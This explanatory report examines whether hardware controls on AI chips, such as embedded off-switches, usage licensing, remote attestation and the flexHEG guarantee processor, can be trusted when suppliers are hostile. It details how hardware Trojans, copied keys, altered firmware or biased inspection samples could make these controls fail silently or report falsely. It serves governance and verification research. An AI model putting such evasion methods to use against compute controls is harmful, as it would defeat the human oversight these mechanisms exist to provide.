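# Can AI Shutdown and Compute-Governance Hardware Be Trusted if Its Supply Chain Is Hostile?

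## The hardware, its supply chain and the ways it could be altered

AI accelerators are chips specialised for training and running AI models, and developers of the most capable models use hundreds of thousands of them. Accelerators are harder to copy than data or algorithms because they are physical objects that only a handful of companies make. For that reason, researchers and lawmakers have proposed building controls on AI into the chips themselves, or into the boxes and buildings around them. Safety hardware is a general name for these controls and covers any physical component meant to stop, limit, monitor or verify the use of AI chips.

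Suppose that a regulator, or a government monitoring a treaty partner, relies on an off-switch inside an accelerator chip. If the chip's owner breaks the agreed rules, the regulator withholds a signal and the chip stops. But other organisations designed and made the chip. A company such as Nvidia designed it, using some circuits bought from suppliers. A foundry, which makes chips from other companies' designs, manufactured it. Further firms packaged and tested it, loaded its secret keys and delivered it to the data centre. The regulator has a specification, some test results and a finished component with perhaps 80 billion transistors. Does it have good reason to believe that the switch works, if one of those firms, or one employee, wanted it to fail?

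Lawmakers are already drafting rules that would depend on such mechanisms. The US Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone where they should not. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. In November Congress was still considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The chip industry's trade association had called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could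 implement them. This dispute is about whether the mechanism can be built, not whether a buyer could trust it.

### What the hardware is supposed to do

Usage licensing limits how much a chip can compute before it needs a new licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a licence as a cryptographic key that unlocks a fixed amount of computation. A meter tracks usage, and when the allowance runs out, a throttle slows or stops the chip until a new licence arrives. To reject forged licences, old ones and ones issued for other chips, the chip needs the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, a record of the last licence number and an unchangeable identity number. An off-switch is a stricter version in which the chip does nothing without a fresh licence; *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025)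 proposes one. Intel already sells some chip features through licences. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

On-chip monitoring records a chip's operations, clock cycles, data movement and energy use. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has counters for many of these quantities. Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for governance against a determined opponent, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging.

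A distant regulator also needs to know where a reading came from. In remote attestation, a device sends a signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. A security module inside the chip creates a private key, which stays in the module, and a matching public key, which goes to the verifier, the party that checks the claim. The chip later measures something, such as which firmware it has loaded, and signs the measurement with the private key. The verifier checks the signature against the public key. A match shows that the message came from a holder of the private key and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the measurement was right.

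All of this depends on the private key staying secret and on the small circuit that guards it. Such a component is called the root of trust. It usually holds a secret key, and all of a device's other security claims depend on it. In the H100, the root of trust consists of keys fused into the chip at manufacture, which support attestation and a start-up check that the firmware has a valid signature. If someone else has a copy of those keys, a false statement can still pass the verifier's check.

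Location checks add timing to the same procedure. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the area further. A slow reply proves little, because either network congestion or distance could have caused the delay.

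Enclosures protect a chip, a server or a whole rack from physical interference. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves visible or measurable signs of opening that an inspector can find later. A tamper-responsive one also reacts, for example by erasing keys or disabling the device. Both kinds are harder to engineer for AI chips than for smart cards, because AI chips draw hundreds of watts and the heat has to escape through the enclosure.

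A data-centre power cut-off uses breakers or controllers outside the accelerator to cut electricity to a hall or a building. It does not rely on the chip, though its controllers also come from suppliers. Power meters can also help with monitoring, but Ansari points out that power draw alone does not distinguish AI training from other workloads such as climate simulation.

### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip or circuit that makes it behave differently from its approved design. An accidental flaw may do as much damage, but it isn't designed to escape testing. A Trojan may act all the time or only under some rare condition, in which case the chip behaves normally during tests. Unlike most software faults, a Trojan remains for the life of the device.

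The Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) warned that chip manufacturing was leaving the United States and that unauthorised features might appear in military components as a result. According to the report, "Trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication", and neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably find an alteration. The military bought only 1 or 2 per cent of the world's chips and had little power to change the industry. The Board advises the Secretary of Defense, but its conclusions were not the Department's official position.

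The Board judged that ordinary commercial chips carried less risk as long as their makers could not tell which ones would end up in weapons. AI safety hardware lacks this protection, because everyone who handles a data-centre accelerator knows what it is for and, if the law requires an off-switch, knows that it contains one.

### From design blocks to the data hall

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a chip's life into eight stages but notes that no standard list exists. An accelerator's path runs roughly as follows.

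At the design stage, engineers describe the chip's functions in a specialised programming language, license ready-made blocks from other companies, and use software from specialist vendors to turn the design into a network of logic gates. Staff at all of these companies have some access. A licensed block may contain an undocumented function, and compromised software could add one. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) puts the probability that every party to a modern chip is trusted at "close to zero", though this is a judgement and not a measurement. A change at this stage enters the design file, so the finished chip may match the file and still carry the unwanted function. This defeats any inspection that compares the chip with the file and assumes the file is unaltered.

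**Layout and hand-off.** The software places standard cells, which are small ready-made logic circuits from a library, and draws the wires between them. This produces the layout, a geometric drawing of the chip's layers, which the designer sends to the foundry. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) lists the people who could change the layout before it is manufactured: someone who intercepts the file, someone who breaks into the foundry's storage or submission portal, or a single foundry employee. The production line would then manufacture the altered version, even if no one else was involved in the attack.

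**Masks and fabrication.** The layout is used to make the masks, the stencils that print each layer onto silicon. The foundry holds the entire layout and has engineers who can work out which parts are critical. It could add, remove or replace circuits, or adjust materials and dimensions so that a part wears out early. Dorschel and colleagues concede that against a foundry with unrestricted freedom "no practical defenses are feasible", and they study a more limited attacker who only exchanges cells from the same library. Any success at detection has to be interpreted with such limits on the attacker in mind.

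**Packaging.** An accelerator is several pieces of silicon in one package, typically processors and memory joined by a connecting layer. The packaging firm handles all of them and could substitute a piece or alter a connection. Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi (2026), in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST*, observe that packages increasingly combine pieces from several vendors, so a buyer must assess a network of contributors. At NIST's workshop in January 2026, participants broadly agreed that no single company could solve chip tracing, but few wanted to replace their internal systems with a universal one. In May, NIST was only about to start on a prototype.

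**Testing.** Test houses, often in another country, apply inputs to the chips and compare the outputs with the specification, mainly to find manufacturing defects. Even an honestly run test can miss a dormant alteration. A dishonest tester can also skip the test or approve a chip that failed. Rekhi and colleagues consider this stage critical to security even though, in their account, nobody inserts a Trojan there.

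**Keys and firmware.** The next step is provisioning, when secret keys and firmware (the low-level software that controls the device) are loaded, though some chips generate or receive their keys earlier. Whoever runs this step may be able to copy a key, record which key went into which chip, or install different firmware, all without changing the silicon. This may be a modest worry for an ordinary processor, but attestation relies on the keys and firmware as its root of trust.

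**Shipping and installation.** Distributors, carriers and server assemblers all handle the chip before its owner does. They could swap it, change its firmware, or alter the circuit board around it. Some protective electronics work only when powered, so O'Gara and colleagues raise the possibility of keeping the hardware powered throughout transport. The owner then installs the chip and has physical access to it for years. Chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, but a regulator's off-switch has to resist the user. According to Ansari, the H100's existing protections suit cloud customers sharing a machine but do not defend the processor against physical attack.

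Rekhi and colleagues' claim that Trojans can enter a chip only before packaging is reasonable for mass production but too strict as a general rule. Ansari lists specialised laboratories among a state's resources, and these can edit the circuits of finished chips one at a time. The rule also helps little with multi-part packages, where an alteration could come as a whole component. An attacker can also copy a key or alter firmware without putting a Trojan in the silicon.

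### What an attacker might want

An attacker's simplest aim is to make a safety function fail silently. An off-switch could pass its acceptance test but leave the chip running when the regulator withholds a licence. Similarly, a throttle could fail to slow the chip, or a meter could stop counting. A faulty switch may leave the regulator worse off than having no switch, because the regulator may have permitted a larger data centre on the assumption that the switch worked.

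An attacker may prefer hardware that reports falsely. The mechanism appears to work normally, with readings arriving on time and every signature valid, but the count is too low or the firmware differs from what the statement describes. Location checks are vulnerable to the same kind of deception. O'Gara and colleagues note that if an owner can extract a chip's private key and load it into a second chip, the second chip can respond in place of the first from another location.

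The remaining aim is to turn the mechanism against the chips' users. If a regulator can stop an accelerator, anyone who steals the regulator's authority could stop it too, perhaps along with every other chip of that model. A reporting channel might also leak trade secrets or military information. The legitimate controller could abuse the mechanism as well, without altering anything. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which gave government agencies a built-in way to access users' voice messages. According to O'Gara and colleagues, privacy concerns and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely adopted.

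Different people have these aims. An owner who wants more computation benefits from an off-switch that doesn't work or a meter that undercounts, and the owner's rival benefits from remote disablement. Who counts as a "hostile supplier" therefore depends on who is judging. A US regulator may worry about a packaging plant abroad, while a country that imports the chips may worry about the American designer and the government behind it. Ansari expects many states to reject a remote off-switch for this reason, however well it is engineered.

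### Who the attacker might be

What an attacker can do to the hardware depends partly on its resources. In Ansari's analysis, a company trying to avoid licence fees or reporting duties will mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks, which existing techniques can in principle deal with. A well-funded criminal group can add physical methods, such as inferring secrets from a chip's power use. A state can take chips apart and edit them, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one is implausible even for a state. Ansari therefore regards supply-chain compromise as the graver danger from states, because one change at the designer, foundry or packaging firm reaches a whole production run. The industry's dependence on Nvidia and TSMC makes governance through chips practicable, but it also makes such a compromise easier because an attacker needs to infiltrate very few organisations.

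An attacker's position in the supply chain matters as much as its money. Rekhi and colleagues rank combinations of attackers on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means that the designer, integrator (the firm that assembles the design blocks) and manufacturer all collude to insert Trojans. The threat falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They reason that a designer knows the circuit well enough to hide a change, while a manufacturer must add hardware that inspectors might find. The scores give an order, not a measured risk, and the reasoning doesn't fit the kind of attacker Dorschel and colleagues study, who swaps one cell for another and adds nothing. Perez and Pagliarini also consider manufacturing the typical place for an attack, so the ranking is unsettled. Designers and manufacturers still call for different checks, because only a manufacturer's change would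 show up as a difference from the design file.

Finally, attackers differ in whether they need to stay hidden. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a scale that runs from opponents who spend little and greatly fear discovery, through those who spend heavily but still want to avoid being caught, to those who don't care if they are caught. Ansari argues that against states the hardware need only be tamper-evident, as in international nuclear inspections, meaning that a government that attacks its own chips should leave traces that inspectors can find. That standard is sensible for tampering after the hardware is sealed, provided the government still cares about its reputation. But an intact seal doesn't rule out an alteration made before sealing. And an owner who has decided to leave the treaty won't mind a broken seal, so only a mechanism that destroys the keys or disables the chip is useful against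 that owner.

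## What the designers of AI off-switches and monitors assume about their suppliers

Researchers have mostly designed AI safety hardware to resist an owner who has a working accelerator and wants to remove its controls. They say much less about a supplier who sabotages the controls before delivery. Each proposal still depends on certain parts, people or factories being trustworthy, and some researchers specify which.

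### An off-switch made of thousands of small blocks

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives the most detailed design for an off-switch. Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an accelerator. Each block does a minor but essential job, such as sending a packet of data left or right according to the first digit of the packet's address, and stops doing it when its permission runs out. The design doesn't rely on sending the chip a "stop" message, which might never reach a stolen chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection.

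Every block goes through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its essential logic does not run.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the chip passes it to the authoriser (a regulator, for example), probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with a private key that it keeps away from the chip. The result is a licence that works only for that nonce.
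4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts its essential logic until another licence arrives.

The nonce stops an owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, a new 128-bit nonce would have about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching an earlier one. That figure holds only if the generator is random, which Petrie says can be hard to verify. Some blocks could therefore build their nonces from a stored identity number and a counter.

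The blocks would take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors at four per gate. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, about 0.5 per cent of an 80-billion-transistor chip such as Nvidia's H100. Ansari thinks this budget looks tight once each block has defences against physical attack, judging by what such defences require in smart cards and payment terminals. But even blocks ten times larger would occupy only about 5 per cent of the chip, so this objection concerns the design's cost more than its feasibility.

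### What ten thousand copies protect against

Petrie argues that the blocks reverse the usual situation in security, where a defender has to stop every attack but an attacker has to succeed only once. To use a locked chip, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them.

The argument is strong against someone tampering with finished chips. If a skilled laboratory could alter one block safely 99 times out of 100, its chance of altering 5,000 blocks in a row without an accident would be less than 1 in 10²¹, and it would have to start again on the next chip. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so unlocking a handful at great expense would not defeat the design.

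However, this multiplication works only if the blocks fail independently. Copies of one design, printed from the same masks in the same factory, can share a fault. If there is a 1 per cent chance that someone has altered the common design so that every block fails, the whole switch has at least a 1 per cent chance of failing, whether the chip has ten blocks or ten thousand. An accidental design mistake would have the same effect. Petrie's more ambitious threat model includes states that take part in chip design and manufacturing, so the off-switch is supposed to withstand such tampering.

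As a partial remedy, Petrie suggests that the designer draw several physical layouts of the same block and use different cryptographic methods in different blocks, including some that quantum computers should not be able to break. One variant uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, of which the authoriser has a copy, and each licence must reproduce 50 bits that the block picks at random. After roughly 100 licences over five years, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would need about 2²⁵ guesses to forge a licence, which would take about a year at one guess per second.

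Using a variety of algorithms would limit the damage if somebody broke one of them. It is a weaker defence against a supplier, because the same company may still assemble all the variants into one layout and the same foundry would still print them. The main block stores no secrets, but some variants have secret bits that somebody must load, and the copies must be kept safe. Petrie assumes that this happens while the chip is still in "a trusted facility", which a regulator facing a hostile supply chain may not have.

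To address supply-chain compromise, Petrie recommends auditing the final design for changes in the design file, then taking apart and imaging a statistical sample of the manufactured chips to look for changes made afterwards. A further audit of the layout would confirm that every route for data or computation passes through several blocks. Petrie doesn't say how large the sample should be or how closely the auditors would have to look.

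Both checks are demanding. An auditor would need the full layout of a commercial accelerator, which its designer normally keeps secret. Imaging destroys the chip, because a laboratory has to remove its layers one at a time to photograph them. *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of research on reverse engineering chips, reports that the work requires skilled specialists and equipment costing millions of dollars, so it happens mainly in national security and supply-chain assurance. The images are also useful only if inspectors can compare them with a design file or chip that they assume is unaltered. Petrie acknowledges that outsiders could trust the switch only after "detailed investigation into the design, manufacturing, and key provisioning".

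### Licences enforced by firmware

Adding new blocks to accelerators takes years, so researchers have also considered enforcing licences with existing chips. In *Part II* of a three-part study of AI verification hardware, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe firmware that would stop an accelerator unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically authorised it. In a RAND proposal that Ansari summarises, an accelerator without a current licence would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

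A firmware lock depends on secure boot, which checks the firmware's signature at start-up, and rollback protection, which rejects old versions. Some chips already have both features. Petrie and Aarne say that physical interference at start-up can defeat the signature check on a chip without suitable defences. Petrie's embedded blocks are partly a response to such single points of failure.

A regulator using firmware licences must also trust the manufacturer. Whoever controls the manufacturer's signing key could sign firmware that ignores licences, and every chip of that model would accept it. Petrie and Aarne add that auditors may find it harder to verify firmware on a proprietary chip than on a processor made for the purpose.

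The key that signs the licences also needs protection, both in this scheme and in the embedded one. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) treats custody of this key as a basic trust assumption, because whoever holds it is in effect the governing authority. A regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives could hold it. Petrie would require several parties to cooperate before anyone could use the key, and would give different batches of chips different keys so that one theft did not unlock them all. These precautions protect against a thief or a corrupt official, but not against a fault in the circuit that checks the licence.

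### A small processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first part of the same study, proposes a more general system called flexHEG. It has two main parts. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing in both directions. A tamper-responsive secure enclosure surrounds both chips. Besides erasing their keys, the enclosure could destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

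The guarantee processor could sign a statement that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a training run that exceeds a computation limit. A specified group, such as a majority of treaty members, would have to sign any change to those rules. If the owner didn't install the latest update within perhaps three months, the processor would stop the accelerator.

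FlexHEG reduces how much hardware a verifier has to trust. The accelerator can remain a proprietary chip with tens of billions of transistors, while the guarantee processor can be smaller, simpler and open to public inspection. In the version Petrie and Aarne favour for robust guarantees, all traffic passes through the guarantee processor, which can treat the accelerator as a black box. The verifier still has to trust the guarantee processor and the enclosure, and Petrie and colleagues say the supply chain for both must be secure enough to satisfy every party. They concede that an early international system would not be entirely trustworthy, partly because nobody from other countries would have watched the chips being made, but they would accept it as a temporary measure if nothing better existed.

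To guard against backdoors in the guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. This would help to expose a foundry that departed from the design, but the designer could have hidden a subtle weakness in the published version. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, both of which were public. They propose that experts from rival states justify each design choice to one another or, if suspicion remains, design the processor together from scratch. They expect the enclosure to be harder to agree on, because engineers can't verify physical defences mathematically to the same extent as a processor's logic.

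Another option is an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture. The public could audit the configuration, and the chip's regular structure might make physical changes easier to spot. The user can also choose among configurations that do the same job, so the foundry would have trouble predicting which part of the chip would perform which function. Petrie and Aarne think this would make many hardware Trojans impractical. The user would still have to place some trust in the foundry, because it makes the underlying chip.

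### Several manufacturers and a vote

The remaining option comes closest to solving the shared-fault problem. A flexHEG device could contain guarantee processors from different manufacturers, all running the same instructions, and compare their outputs. With three processors, the device could follow the majority.

Petrie and Aarne warn, however, that using several manufacturers may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the accelerator. How serious this is depends on the voting rule. The table shows how many compromised processors it would take to cause each kind of failure, assuming the circuit comparing their outputs is not compromised.

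| Arrangement | To approve a false result | To stop the accelerator |
|---|---:|---:|
| One processor | 1 | 1 |
| Two that must agree | 2 | 1 |
| Three with majority voting | 2 | 2 |
| Three that must all agree | 3 | 1 |

Requiring every processor to approve gives the best protection against false approval, but it lets any one supplier shut the accelerator down. Majority voting tolerates one bad processor, whether it wrongly approves or wrongly refuses. The choice depends on which failure the parties fear more, and a regulator and a data-centre owner are likely to disagree about that.

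Aarne and Petrie apply the two-processor arrangement to rival blocs of countries. Each bloc would design and manufacture its own processor to a common specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the result if the blocs did not collude. Aarne and Petrie estimate that this duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost, which they do not consider prohibitive.

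Even so, an error in the shared specification could appear in every processor. If the manufacturers all worked from one open-source design, a flaw in that design could too. Both blocs must also trust the mechanism that compares the processors' outputs. Aarne and Petrie would put it inside several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc, but they leave the technical details for later. They also consider letting each bloc build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since each would then want them to be strong. They reject letting a bloc build the guarantee processor for its rival's chips, because it might then be able to restrict those chips unexpectedly.

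Aarne and Petrie would combine these designs with close supervision of the factories. An international body would lock production equipment so it could make only the approved design, and representatives of each major bloc would be on site at all times. Finished processors would go to randomly chosen test sites run by someone other than the manufacturer. Inspectors would extensively test perhaps one device in a thousand and image at least some of those. Each customer would receive a random selection of devices, so an attacker who compromised a batch could not arrange to buy it. Aarne and Petrie think even an imperfect version of this regime would probably make production a less attractive target than other parts of the system.

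That conclusion is plausible for an attack on a single batch, but nobody has tried the regime, and much of it checks whether chips match an approved design. The second part of the study is less optimistic about the design itself. In an appendix on threats, Petrie and Aarne note that the states subject to verification may help design and manufacture the equipment, and could introduce subtle weaknesses that "may be highly difficult to confidently protect against".

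### Building the processor in or adding it later

A manufacturer could build the guarantee processor into the accelerator or its circuit board, or another company could make it separately and attach it to existing machines. Petrie and Aarne think integration gives better security against the owner. Signals that stay inside a chip are hard to intercept, and if the same masks print both the accelerator and the guarantee processor, nobody can divert accelerators before the processor is added.

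Integration also makes everyone more dependent on the accelerator's designer and foundry. Deeply embedded circuits are harder for outsiders to audit, though the designer could confine them to a separate block and publish that part. Integration would also be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate 1 to 4 years to change all the leading accelerator designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work. They wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, which is one reason they also looked at retrofitting.

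For retrofitting, Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card, which carries data between an accelerator's server and the rest of the cluster. Some data-centre companies already replace the standard card with their own. If the card came from a separate supplier, the accelerator's maker would not also make the device that monitors it. But an owner could disconnect a separate part more easily, so the enclosure would have to hold the card and the accelerator together. The card would also pass through more hands before installation, and Petrie and Aarne say it may need additional supply-chain security. A state that distrusts the accelerator's designer may still prefer this arrangement, because it would have more say in who makes the guarantee processor.

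### How far the designs have got

Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured flexHEG or the embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attack. An earlier flexHEG prototype measured an accelerator's power use at high resolution but did not test the guarantee processor and enclosure together.

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. They range from cloud companies' billing records to off-switches, and Ansari rated each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. A domestic regulator could already use several, including cloud records and account suspensions. A treaty between rivals would need stronger mechanisms, such as on-chip meters, flexHEG, hardware off-switches and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained. All four still need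 research and development. The main exception is physical inspection, which suits treaties and is available today, although it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously.

The ratings are one author's reading of published work, not a survey of experts, and secret projects may be further along. Ansari estimates that the most important mechanisms will take six to eight years or more to develop and widely deploy. By then, chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries, leaving governments with less power to require the hardware. Ansari therefore advises lawmakers to fund research instead of passing rules that assume the mechanisms already exist.

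Ansari proposes a security standard of tamper evidence rather than tamper-proofing. This makes the engineering easier but still depends on honest suppliers. Inspectors would look for signs such as inconsistencies in a chip registry or unexpected structures in a chip's cross-section. To recognise an unexpected structure, they would need a trusted reference, as Petrie's sampling scheme also does. Petrie and Aarne would accept tamper evidence for checking past conduct, but not for enforcing promises about the future.

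Newer technical work has not removed the dependence on suppliers. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose slowing a chip by restricting its internal memory system, partly because they regard a full-chip shutdown as a single point of failure. In simulations of an Nvidia A100 accelerator, cutting some memory resources to one-eighth of normal reduced performance by up to 80 per cent, and the controls needed fewer than about 10,000 additional one-bit storage circuits. The simulations are good evidence that throttling could work with little added circuitry, but they don't show whether it would withstand a hostile supplier, because Ma and colleagues assume that neither an AI system nor a human attacker can alter the chip's hardware.

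Other 2026 publications question that kind of assumption. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, notes that users cannot rule out a manufacturer's backdoor in a processor or its remote attestation system. If the manufacturer colluded with a spy agency, they could produce valid attestations for a fake secure device and add it to a network, perhaps without anyone noticing. This would not necessarily let them read data on genuine devices. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that flexHEG needs cooperation from very few private companies, essentially Nvidia and TSMC, and that older chips would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none.

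*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviews the available ways of checking chips from design through manufacturing and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips and neutral third parties doing the verification. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites that finding as a reason to design a monitoring system in which the two sides never have to trust the same processor.

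## What theory says a buyer can learn about a chip made by someone else

Petrie's off-switch and the flexHEG processor would both rely on inspectors to examine finished chips. How much those inspectors could learn is partly a mathematical question, and some limits would remain however good their equipment became.

### Why a chip can pass every test and still be altered

The cheapest examination is the functional test that test houses already run. A tester can try every possible input on a very small circuit, since one with eight one-bit inputs and no memory has only 256 cases. But a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying a billion of them per second would take about 10²² years. Memory makes exhaustive testing even harder, because the output may depend on what the chip has stored, and each extra bit of storage doubles the number of possible states.

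Manufacturers need far fewer tests because they are looking for accidental defects, not hidden functions. A functional test misses a Trojan if it never creates the conditions that activate the Trojan (Ashok, Turner and colleagues, 2022, *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*).

*Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography* (Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2021) proves how much testing can achieve. Suppose a chip gives wrong answers on a small fraction q of its possible inputs, scattered at random, and a tester tries T inputs. The chip passes every test with probability (1 − q)ᵀ. If q is 1/T, this is about 37 per cent, so a chip that is wrong on one input in a million has that chance of passing a million tests. If it is wrong on just one of 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, a million tests will find the fault only about once in 18 trillion attempts. Choosing the inputs cleverly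 doesn't help a tester who has no idea where the wrong answers are.

An error rate of one in a million might be tolerable in a chip that processes video, but it is not reassuring in an off-switch, which has to act correctly in a rare situation.

Chakraborty and colleagues also looked for low-overhead ways to keep checking chips after the laboratory tests. In their design, a small trusted circuit sends the same input to some of 12 untrusted copies of a chip and compares the answers. They proved that this will almost certainly catch Trojans that cause errors much more often than 1/T. But the proof assumes that the chip's behaviour doesn't depend on its history and that the inputs are independent of one another. A usage meter violates the first assumption because it has to keep a record of past use.

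*Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) showed that testing can support stronger, definite guarantees when the chip is also designed to make Trojans harder to use. In one such scheme, which Chakraborty and colleagues describe, a trusted circuit splits each input into three scrambled shares and sends them to three separate untrusted circuits. No untrusted circuit receives the real input, so none can detect an input meant to trigger a Trojan. The tester also tests each circuit a random number of times, up to T, so that the circuit cannot detect when testing has ended. The device then gives correct answers for up to about T/2 uses, after which it must stop. A million tests would allow at most 500,000 uses. That many might be plenty for a circuit that checks a few licences a day, but an AI accelerator's arithmetic units would reach that limit in a fraction of a second.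 The scheme still needs a trusted circuit to split the inputs and reassemble the answers.

The Defense Science Board's 2005 report reproduces a briefing by Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, a chip industry research consortium, who thought foreign-made chips "unlikely to be verifiable by non-destructive testing". He compared the search for revealing test signals to the travelling-salesman problem, for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. This was a judgement on a slide, not a proof, but *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) similarly concludes that comprehensive inspection is infeasible because a finished chip is a black box.

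### How many chips to take apart

An inspector who can't learn enough about the chips from outside can take some apart and draw conclusions about the rest. Petrie proposed this for the off-switch but didn't say how large the sample should be, which we can work out with a short calculation.

Let f be the fraction of a large batch that somebody has altered, and d the probability that an inspection recognises an altered chip. A chip picked at random is both altered and recognised with probability fd, so a single inspection finds nothing with probability 1 − fd. If the inspections are independent, n of them all find nothing with probability (1 − fd)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one altered chip is therefore

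1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ.

The table gives the number of chips an inspector must examine for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

| Share of batch altered (f) | Every altered chip recognised (d = 1) | Half recognised (d = 0.5) | One in ten recognised (d = 0.1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

When fd is small, the required sample is about 3/(fd) chips, so halving either the share of altered chips (f) or the inspector's skill at detecting them (d) doubles the number of chips to inspect. If d is zero, no sample is large enough.

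Suppose a foundry delivers a million accelerators and has disabled the off-switch in 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent. An inspector who recognises every altered chip needs to destroy only 299 chips, picked at random, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. That is about 0.03 per cent of the delivery. This is encouraging for Petrie's off-switch, which is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. In a delivery of ten million, 299 would still be enough if 1 per cent were altered, but an attacker who needs only 10,000 chips could alter just 0.1 per cent, and the inspector would then have to destroy 2,995 for the same chance.

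If the foundry has altered only one chip in the million, the formula no longer applies, because it assumes that removing the sample hardly changes the batch. The chance of picking the altered chip is the share of the batch in the sample. For 95 per cent confidence, the inspector would have to destroy 950,000 chips to approve the remaining 50,000. Even if the foundry had altered 100 chips, an inspector who examined 299 would miss all of them about 97 per cent of the time.

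Aarne and Petrie propose testing one device in a thousand and imaging at least some of the tested devices. From a million devices, inspectors would select 1,000. Assuming they recognised every alteration, they would almost certainly catch a foundry that had altered 1 per cent of the devices if they imaged all 1,000, and would have a 63 per cent chance if they imaged only 100.

A clean result means that if at least 1 per cent of the chips had been altered, the inspector would probably have found one. It doesn't mean that the batch is 95 per cent likely to be unaltered, because that also depends on how likely the supplier was to cheat, which the inspector can't learn from the sample.

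### When the sample misleads

All these figures assume that the sample is random and that the attacker cannot influence which chips are picked. Ashok and colleagues describe a foundry that uses a second set of masks to alter only part of a batch, which would be worthwhile if the expected gain exceeded the cost of the masks. If the foundry also chose which chips to send to the inspector, it could send only unaltered ones, and the inspector would learn nothing about the rest.

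*ZTEE*, a proposal for trustworthy chip supply chains from the cryptocurrency research organisation Flashbots, describes a way to prevent this. The seller would register every chip before anyone knew which ones would be inspected, and a public source of randomness would then pick the sample. After inspection, the remaining chips would go to buyers at random, as in Aarne and Petrie's scheme. The register has to be complete, because a sample can't represent chips that left the factory unregistered. The buyer also needs a reason to believe the inspector's report, which is a problem for certification.

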